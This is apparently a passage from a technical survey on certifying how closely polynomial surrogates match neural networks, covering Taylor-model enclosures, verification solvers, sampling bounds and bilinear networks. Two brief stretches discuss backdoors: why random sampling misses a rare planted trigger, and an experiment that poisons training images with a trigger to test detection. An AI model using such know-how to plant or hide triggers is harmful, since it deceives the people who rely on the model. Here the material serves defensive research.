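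Take the network ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y) with both inputs between −1/2 and 1/2. Both weighted sums lie between −1 and 1. At −1, 0 and 1, ReLU equals 0, 0 and 1, which makes its Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 equal to (t + 1)²/4. At t = 0 this is 1/4, so

ReLU(t) = t²/4 + t/2 + 1/8 ± 1/8.

We substitute x + y and x − y for t and subtract. The squares leave xy, the linear terms leave y, and the constants cancel. The two errors add up, and the result is

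y + xy ± 1/4.

By coincidence, this is the quadratic that the Taylor series gave for the SiLU version of the network. The bound is exact because at x = y = 1/2 the network gives 1 and the polynomial gives 0.75.

Now suppose that the network has a second hidden layer, which applies ReLU to this output. The polynomial q = y + xy lies between −3/4 and 3/4, so q plus its error r lies between −1 and 1, and we can use the same enclosure again. Multiplying out gives

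(q + r)²/4 + (q + r)/2 + 1/8 = q²/4 + q/2 + 1/8 + (qr/2 + r²/4 + r/2).

The last bracket lies between −0.219 and 0.234. To keep the degree at 2, we also drop the terms xy²/2 and x²y²/4 from q²/4, which together lie between −0.063 and 0.078. Finally we add the new ReLU's own error of 1/8 in each direction. The surrogate for the whole network is

1/8 + y/2 + xy/2 + y²/4,

and the network minus the surrogate lies between −0.41 and 0.44. The network's output runs from 0 to 1, so the constant 1/2 already has an error of only 0.5. After two layers, the certificate is worth very little.

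The error does reach 0.4375 at x = y = 1/2, so more careful arithmetic can't improve the certificate. That would take a better polynomial or a smaller region. Raising the degree of the Bernstein polynomial reduces the error slowly. On the interval from −1 to 1, its error for ReLU after the shift is about 0.2/√n at degree n, so an error of 0.01 takes a degree of about 400, while the best polynomial needs only degree 14. We can also put the best quadratic, t²/2 + t/2 + 1/16, into the Taylor model, because we know its error is 1/16. The first layer then gives y + 2xy ± 1/8, which halves the certified error.

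### POLAR and its successors

Some of the growth in the error bound in deeper networks comes from interval arithmetic. Suppose two neurons have errors r and s, each between −1 and 1. The next layer computes their sum and their difference, and the layer after that adds the two. The true error is 2r, which lies between −2 and 2. If we record only intervals, the sum and the difference each get an error between −2 and 2, and adding them gives −4 to 4. Huang and colleagues avoid this in POLAR by storing the weights that multiply each error and computing the interval only at the end.

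One test of POLAR used a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, controlled by a sigmoid network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. In a typical setting, storing the weights shrank the final error interval for one variable from 0.0018 to 0.00022. With a larger set of starting states, only the full method with polynomials of degree 4 finished all 50 control steps, in 1,271 seconds. An earlier tool, Verisig 2.0, took more than five hours for the first three steps, and its error intervals had grown to about 10^15 at the fourth.

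A polynomial of degree 4 in 12 variables has up to 1,820 coefficients for each output, so these surrogates are fairly compact. POLAR handled controllers with up to five layers and 200 neurons per layer. The size of the starting region was a more serious limit, because the running time rose quickly as the region grew.

The software can also contain mistakes. *POLAR-Express* (2023) compared a faster version of POLAR with other tools and found that the sets of states computed by one of them, CORA, did not contain all the simulated paths. A correct enclosure must contain every possible path, so those results were not valid certificates.

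Most such tools still use Taylor expansions for smooth functions. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) develops an alternative based on Chebyshev polynomials. It excludes rational functions, although they fit activation functions well, because applying a quotient of polynomials would produce sets that the method cannot represent exactly.

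### Exact error formulas

Enclosures for tanh often fail because the Taylor series diverges once the weighted sum reaches π/2. Sanchirico and colleagues get around this by first writing tanh as a combination of sine waves:

tanh(t) = ∫ sin(ξt) / sinh(πξ/2) dξ, with ξ running from 0 to infinity.

Replacing each sine with its full power series recovers the Taylor series of tanh. With a fixed number of terms, the sine series is accurate only when ξt is not too large, so the AMITE method also cuts off the integral at a finite frequency, chosen to suit the range of t. This gives a polynomial that works on an interval of any chosen length.

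The error then has an exact formula with two parts, one for the missing frequencies and one for the missing terms of the sine series. The same approach works for ReLU, but the polynomials are less accurate than they could be. At degree 50 on the interval from −20 to 20, AMITE's coefficients for ReLU imply an error of 0.31 at the corner, while the best polynomial of that degree has an error of about 0.06.

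Sanchirico and colleagues put these polynomials into Taylor models and bounded the outputs of tanh networks with three to seven layers, on input intervals up to 2 wide. Ordinary Taylor models diverged to infinity in many of the same cases. The method also handled four ReLU networks with a single hidden layer of 12,000 neurons, taking an average of 264 seconds each. It finds the largest error on an interval by numerically searching the exact formula, which slightly weakens the guarantee because the resulting error interval is valid only if the search finds the true maximum.

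### Solvers for network verification

A different approach is to ask whether the error exceeds 0.1 anywhere in this region. We can build one large network that computes the difference between the original network and the surrogate, then give it to a general verification tool. The tool proves that the error never exceeds 0.1 in the region, finds an input where it does, or runs out of time.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 such tools, with α,β-CROWN first. α,β-CROWN encloses each activation function between two straight lines and combines these into linear bounds on the output. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases, for example by treating a ReLU's positive and negative inputs separately, and computes tighter bounds for each. The competition's new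 file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows questions about several networks at once, which is convenient for comparing a network with a surrogate.

The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Deciding which answers are wrong is hard because computers round numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated conditions, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the conditions exactly. Ladner and colleagues note that rounding can still change the verdict in borderline cases.

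### Why exact certification is hard

In the worst case, even a simple surrogate is hard to certify. Consider 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". We can turn any such list into a ReLU network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. In a clause, "a" stands for the input a, and "not c" stands for 1 − c. Let F be the sum of

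- ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's three terms), for every clause, and
- the distance from each input to the nearer of 0 and 1.

The network outputs ReLU(1 − F). If some assignment satisfies every clause, F is 0 there and the output is 1.

If no assignment satisfies every clause, F is at least 1 everywhere. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that violates some clause, so all three of that clause's terms round to 0. If the terms add up to s before rounding, the clause contributes at least 1 − s to F, and the distances for its three variables contribute another s. The total is at least 1, so the network's output is 0 everywhere.

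So proving that the constant 0 stays within 1/2 of this network also proves that no assignment satisfies the clauses. The network has only two hidden layers, with one neuron per clause, two per variable and one at the end. A method that always certified surrogates in polynomial time would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which nobody knows how to do.

This result concerns the worst case. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) stress that solvers often handle large instances of such problems anyway. They report that one important class of solvers has become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

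### How large are the networks?

Whether a surrogate can be certified faithful depends on the size of the input region the proof must cover. The 2026 competition included VGG16, an older image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but a typical question in the competition is whether small changes to one given image can change its label. Certifying a surrogate for all images requires a proof over a far larger region.

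In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) worked with image classifiers of up to 2.3 million parameters and with a small transformer. Their networks use Bernstein polynomials as activation functions, which makes bounds quick to compute because a polynomial in Bernstein form on an interval lies between its smallest and largest coefficients. For t² on the interval from −1 to 1, the coefficients are 1, −1 and 1, so the bounds are −1 and 1, although the true minimum is 0. On the interval from 0 to 1, the coefficients are 0, 0 and 1, and the bounds are exact.

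Splitting intervals tightens the bounds, but halving every neuron's interval in a 400-neuron network would create 2^400 cases. Albool and Shoukry show that the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the output is the sum of separate contributions from each neuron. Halving a neuron's interval cuts its contribution to about a quarter, so their method can calculate in advance which split will help most.

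Larger models still lack a proof of how closely the surrogate matches the original network. In their transformer example, they trained a polynomial network to imitate part of TinyBERT, a small language model, and proved facts about the imitation. They checked its agreement with TinyBERT only by experiment, so none of those proofs covers TinyBERT.

### Random samples

If an average error is good enough, certification is easy and the number of inputs no longer matters. We draw N inputs independently from the distribution of interest and average the surrogate's errors on them. If every error lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality states that the true average exceeds the observed one by t or more with probability at most

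e^(−2Nt²).

With 10,000 samples, we can be 99% confident that the true average is at most 0.015 above the observed one. If we also want a lower limit, the margin is 0.016 on each side. This method doesn't require access to the network's weights or a Lipschitz constant, and it doesn't assume smoothness. Making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples.

These conditions are easy to break by accident. The errors need a known upper limit, but a polynomial's errors may have none if its inputs are unbounded, so Goel and colleagues restrict their polynomial's outputs to a fixed range. The samples used to measure the error must also not have been used to fit the surrogate. A full quadratic in 784 pixels has so many coefficients that it can usually match 10,000 training images exactly and still be wrong on new ones. If we also use the measurement samples to choose the best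 of 1,000 surrogates, the margin grows from 0.015 to 0.024.

We can also bound how often the surrogate fails. If none of 10,000 samples has an error above the tolerance, we can be 99% confident that at most 0.046% of inputs do, which may be enough for an ordinary user.

The certificate is much less reassuring if someone has planted a trigger, a rare pattern in the input that makes the network misbehave. If the trigger appears in one input in a million, a random sample of 10,000 inputs will miss it 99% of the time, and a 99% chance of seeing it at least once requires 4.6 million inputs. The certificate remains true because such a rare input barely affects the average error, but an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time.

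The guarantee weakens but still holds if the input distribution changes moderately. If no input becomes more than R times as likely as before, the average error can grow at most R-fold. This bound doesn't help against a deliberate attacker, because R then has no useful limit.

### Proofs from interpretability research

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a short list, then looked for ways to prove their accuracy without checking every input. Because the number of possible lists is finite, running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this takes a lot of computation. A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the model works to cover many lists at once, but gives a weaker lower bound on accuracy.

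*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tested 102 strategies for proving lower bounds on a model's accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and explanations that matched the model more closely gave tighter bounds. A proof's length and the tightness of its bound might therefore measure how good an explanation is. The same approach could apply to polynomial surrogates if the proof bounds the surrogate's disagreement with the network instead of mistakes on the task.

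The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation leaves out. Suppose this part consists of 100 terms of size 0.01 with random signs. Their sum is typically about 0.1, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a sum as large as 1. These worst-case bounds grow from layer to layer, much like the worst-case errors when we replace every activation function in a deep network.

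*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine permutations of five objects. For 45% of the networks, the explanation led to a proof of at least 95% accuracy, about three times faster than checking all 14,400 pairs. *Modular Addition without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies the ReLU layer of a transformer that adds numbers and keeps only the remainder. The paper interprets each neuron as the area of one rectangle under a trigonometric curve, so the layer approximates an integral. The error of that approximation limits how far the layer can be from the formula. These are all tiny models with few possible inputs, and a threefold speedup is modest. Still, this is the only approach here in which a better explanation leads directly to a better certificate.

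| Method | What it assumes | What it costs | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of queries | A Lipschitz constant for the difference between network and surrogate | 5^d checks for d inputs, L = 1 and a margin of 0.1 | A uniform error bound |
| Taylor models and other enclosures | The weights | Manageable for one small region, but large regions need many pieces | A uniform error bound on the region, often a loose one |
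| Verification solver | The weights | No known polynomial-time method for the worst case | Whether the error exceeds the tolerance anywhere in the region |
| Random samples | Independent samples and a limit on the size of any error | About 23,000 samples for a margin of 0.01 at 99% confidence, for any number of inputs | An average error bound for the sampled distribution |
| Compact proof | The weights and an explanation of how the model works | Less than checking every input, plus the work of finding the explanation | A lower bound on average accuracy over a finite set of inputs |

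## Can the network itself be built as a polynomial?

A network that only adds and multiplies is already a polynomial, so it needs no surrogate and has no approximation error. The usual building block is the bilinear layer, a gated layer without its activation function.

### A bilinear layer and its tensor

Each neuron h in a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, and each output is a weighted sum of these products:

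output k = Σ_h D_kh (l_h·z)(r_h·z).

Here z = (1, x₁, …, x_d) is the input with a constant 1 in front, which lets the weighted sums include biases. Multiplying out shows that the coefficient of z_i z_j in output k is

B_kij = Σ_h D_kh l_hi r_hj.

These coefficients form a three-dimensional array, or third-order tensor, with one square table B_k for each output. Output k is the quadratic form zᵀB_k z. Since z_i z_j = z_j z_i, we can replace B_kij and B_kji with their average without changing the output. This makes the table symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … and perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, …, and

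output k = λ₁(e₁·z)² + λ₂(e₂·z)² + …

The quadratic y + xy from the first section is a bilinear layer with a single neuron, which multiplies 1 + x by y. With z = (1, x, y), its symmetric table is

| | 1 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **x** | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **y** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The eigenvalues are 0.707, −0.707 and 0. The eigenvectors for the first two are (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.707), so

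y + xy = 0.707(0.5 + 0.5x + 0.707y)² − 0.707(0.5 + 0.5x − 0.707y)².

At x = y = 0.5 the two terms are 0.861 and −0.111, which add up to 0.75, the value of y(1 + x). The eigenvector form is exact but harder to read than y(1 + x), which shows that the effect of y depends on x. Eigenvectors express the function in terms of squares, so a simple product appears as a difference between two squares.

### Image classifiers

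Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained networks with one bilinear layer on images of handwritten digits and clothing. They computed the eigenvectors for each class from the weights and displayed them as images. For digits, the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue usually showed a typical stroke or a whole digit. For clothing, it showed edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

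Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues per class were large enough to matter, and discarding all but a handful lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Networks trained from different random starting points had similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Belrose and Rigg found comparable patterns in quadratics fitted to a ReLU network, whereas these patterns are in the network itself.

Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle with a known answer. A classifier had to output "true" if an image resembled a secret picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. The bilinear network had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector looked like the secret picture. One eigenvector can cover both cases because squaring removes the sign. Other researchers had already solved the puzzle for the original network, which wasn't bilinear, but they needed the training data and a hint. The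 eigenvector method does not apply to that network, so the two tasks were not equally hard.

The eigenvectors also revealed a weakness in a network trained without added noise. Some were concentrated on pixels at the edge of the image that are almost always blank. Without running the network or training the mask, Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to design a mask for those pixels that made the network misclassify digits. This is better evidence than a recognisable picture because it predicts the network's behaviour on unusual inputs.

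### Small language models

In a language model, the outputs of a middle layer don't correspond to classes, so researchers must choose which output directions to study. To choose them, Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which learn a set of directions, called features, and approximate each activation vector by combining a few of them. They studied a 33-million-parameter transformer with bilinear feedforward layers and ordinary attention, trained on children's stories.

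One output feature responds when a negation such as "not" appears where the model would otherwise expect a negative word, and it makes positive words more likely. Its table has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, much like the pair for y + xy. A sentiment feature by itself activates both eigenvectors about equally, so the two squares cancel. When a negation is also present, the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue dominates. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 at large activations.

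Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. They also examined many features in three models with up to 335 million parameters. For most features, the two-eigenvector approximation had a correlation above 0.75 with the true activation, measured only on inputs where the feature was active. But a correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained.

The result also depends on the autoencoder. Training one for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely improved. How simple a layer looks therefore depends partly on the output directions, which are still chosen using data.

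### Stacks of bilinear layers

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, stacked bilinear layers and trained the networks on photographs of house numbers, a dataset called SVHN. With L layers the degree is at most 2^L. The abstract describes the accuracy as equal to that of ordinary networks, but it was 1.5 to 2.2 points lower at every depth:

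| Layers | Highest degree | Bilinear network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

A full polynomial of degree 8 in the 1,024 pixels of a greyscale SVHN image has about 3 × 10^19 coefficients per class, too many to list. Dooms and colleagues instead rank the directions in each layer by how much they contribute to the tensor of the whole network. In the three-layer network, they could remove about 70% of the directions with no loss of accuracy and about 90% with a small loss.

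The ranking also showed that the first two layers were nearly linear. About 90% of the norm of their interaction tables came from products with the constant 1, which leave a signal's degree unchanged. So although the polynomial formally has degree 8, most of its multiplication happens in the last layer. Analysing each layer separately hides this, because no layer looks simple by itself. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to contain more complicated interactions across layers that are harder to interpret.

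### Bilinear attention

A transformer also needs polynomial attention. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, replace softmax with the product of two scores. The output for token i is then a sum over the tokens j that it can see:

Σ_j (x_iᵀA x_j)(x_iᵀC x_j) V x_j.

Each score has degree 2 and V x_j has degree 1, so the whole expression has degree 5. Unlike softmax weights, these weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. A block with bilinear attention followed by a bilinear layer has degree 10, and 12 such blocks have degree 10^12.

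Bilinear attention can take less arithmetic than softmax attention on texts longer than about 16,000 tokens, if the vectors behind each score have 128 entries. The product of the two scores is then a single dot product between vectors with 128² = 16,384 entries, so the model can keep a running sum over earlier tokens instead of comparing every pair. However, the table of attention weights has rank at most 16,384, a limit that softmax attention doesn't have.

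Normalisation is harder to replace because it involves division. Dooms and colleagues divide by an average that they fix after training and absorb into the weights. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues divide once, just before the output weights, by a number computed from the first token, so their language model is an exact polynomial only up to that division.

### What it costs to train

Pearce and colleagues compared feedforward layers in six-layer transformers of about 30 million parameters. The table shows the final loss (lower is better). The two alternatives are gated layers, one with ReLU and one with SiLU.

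| Comparison | Bilinear | ReLU gate | SiLU gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

The SiLU version needed 6% fewer passes through the data to reach the bilinear version's loss, but each pass took longer, so the difference nearly vanished when both versions trained for the same amount of time.

A January 2026 experiment with four language models of about 500 million parameters also replaced attention. Bilinear feedforward layers alone made almost no difference. With bilinear attention too, the model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. The experimenter's own estimate of the true cost ranged from 15% worse to 10% better than a standard transformer, for several reasons:

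- Bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters.
- The training settings came from a project that had tuned them for softmax attention.
- Softmax attention ran faster because it had optimised software, and the comparison assumed equal speed.
- Bilinear versions did much worse in earlier runs with smaller models, perhaps because the settings suited softmax best at that size.

These models also kept standard normalisation, so they were not exact polynomials. Four runs at one size can't show whether the penalty grows or shrinks in much larger models.

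An existing model can also be converted. Pearce and colleagues gradually made the SiLU functions in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, linear over 400 million tokens of further training. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than after the same training without conversion, which corresponds to 5% higher perplexity, and the gap was still shrinking when training ended. The conversion left attention unchanged. Because it produces a new model, conclusions about the converted model need not hold for the original.

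### Comparing two networks by their weights

Polynomial networks allow calculations that are impractical for ordinary ones. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues introduce tensor similarity, a score between −1 and 1 for how closely two networks f and g agree:

s(f, g) = E[f(x)·g(x)] / √(E[|f(x)|²] · E[|g(x)|²]),

where the averages are over standard Gaussian inputs. This is the cosine of the angle between the two functions, and it can be calculated from the weights without any data. For two bilinear layers without biases, each with one output and symmetric tables P and Q, the numerator is

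E[(xᵀPx)(xᵀQx)] = tr(P)·tr(Q) + 2·tr(PQ),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

A cosine score of 1 means that one network is a positive multiple of the other. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the score is 1 only if f − λg has a mean square of zero for some λ > 0. A polynomial with a mean square of zero under a Gaussian is zero everywhere, so f = λg on every input.

For deeper networks, expanding the polynomial is impossible, so the method works through the layers one at a time. It keeps a table G of inner products between the signals in one network and those in the other, starting with the identity matrix. For a neuron (l·z)(r·z) in the first network and (l′·z)(r′·z) in the second, the new inner product is

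(lᵀGl′)(rᵀGr′) + (lᵀGr′)(rᵀGl′).

The output weights of the two layers combine these numbers into the next G, and the diagonal entries of the last G sum to the inner product of the two networks. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of layers, even though the degree doubles with each layer.

This recursion differs from the Gaussian average because it omits the term tr(P)·tr(Q) and accounts for reordering the factors within each layer but not across layers. A score of 1 still proves that the functions are equal up to a positive factor, but equal functions can score lower. For example, one two-layer network can output x²y² by computing x² and y² and then multiplying them, while another computes xy and then squares it. In the first layer, the recursion gives xy an inner product of 0 with both x² and y², so the final score is 0 even though the two functions are identical. Nissen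 Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and explain that accounting for reordering across layers would require writing out the whole tensor.

### Backdoors, forgetting and modular addition

In one experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer bilinear network on SVHN, then continued training with a backdoor. They stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelled those images "9". The trigger then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was 81%. To see whether each measure detected the change, they took the average similarity among checkpoints from the same phase and subtracted the average similarity between phases:

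| What they compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without using the trigger, whereas a comparison on random clean images would miss it. But the method needs checkpoints from before the attack, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have. It also doesn't reveal what the trigger looks like, and a large change in the weights isn't necessarily malicious.

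In the forgetting experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues first trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and added the others one at a time. They then continued training on all ten digits as a control for harmless changes, removed the 9s, and finally put them back. After they removed the 9s, the network resembled, for output "9", its versions from before it had seen a 9, and was nearly orthogonal to those from the control stage. Comparing the weights entry by entry showed this much less clearly.

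In the third experiment, a bilinear layer learned to add two numbers modulo 113. It fitted the training examples almost immediately, but its accuracy on the other examples jumped from chance to perfect only much later. Tensor similarity showed that the function kept changing after that jump. The wave frequencies the network used for the calculation settled only near the end of the 100,000 training steps.

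The largest test used a two-layer, attention-only language model with 2.9 million parameters. Tensor similarity divided its training into phases that other measures did not clearly separate, but the experiment did not establish what had changed between phases.

Real inputs are rarely Gaussian. In networks with four inputs, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs for eight of nine input distributions. For the ninth, where one input was always −10, the correlation was 0.61.

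### A score just below 1

A score of 0.99 limits the average disagreement but constrains the largest one much less. Suppose we scale two one-output networks so that each has a mean-square output of 1. If their exact Gaussian score is s, their mean-squared disagreement is 2(1 − s). A score of 0.99 therefore means a typical disagreement of √0.02, or about 14% of the typical output.

For quadratics with d inputs, the disagreement at any input of length R is at most

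√(2(1 − s)) · √(1 + (R⁴ + d)/2).

For two inputs between −1 and 1, the second factor is at most 2, so a score of 0.99 guarantees a disagreement of at most 0.28. For 784 inputs and an input of typical Gaussian length, R = 28, the second factor is about 555, so the same score guarantees only that the disagreement is at most about 78 times the typical output. Guaranteeing a disagreement of at most 0.1 in this second case would require a score of about 0.99999998.

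The bound can't be improved without knowing more about the networks, because for each input some quadratic with the given mean square reaches it. Such a quadratic responds strongly to one pattern and weakly to almost everything else, as a backdoor would. A score near 1 is therefore poor evidence that two networks agree on rare inputs, even though a score of exactly 1 proves that they do.

### Is an exact polynomial an explanation?

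Nobody builds frontier models this way. They use softmax attention and gated layers with activation functions such as SiLU, so these exact calculations don't apply to them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method, but argue that polynomial networks would still be useful for testing ideas about interpretability.

Exactness alone also explains very little, because any network reproduces its own outputs exactly, whether it uses ReLU or multiplication. The polynomial form lets us use algebra to find eigenvectors, compare functions and calculate the effect of removing a part. If we keep only two eigenvectors so that we can interpret them, the result is again a surrogate with an error. For one layer, the discarded eigenvalues bound that error, which is an advantage over fitting a polynomial to samples.

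People may still be unable to interpret the parts. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that the factors of a tensor do not automatically correspond to topics, grammatical roles or other meaningful concepts. Pearce and colleagues also say that an eigenvector may mix several concepts, especially when many eigenvalues are large. Even for y + xy, the eigenvectors were less helpful than the factored form y(1 + x), and the algebra gave no basis for choosing between them.

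Depth makes the choice much harder, because the number of expanded terms grows exponentially with the number of layers. Leaving the polynomial in layers keeps it compact, but a reader has to follow how thousands of intermediate signals combine. As of 2026, the researcher who ran the 500-million-parameter experiment had not managed to interpret a polynomial transformer the size of GPT-2 Small, and found interpretation hard even on toy algorithmic tasks. The difficulty can't come from approximating activation functions, because these models have none to approximate.
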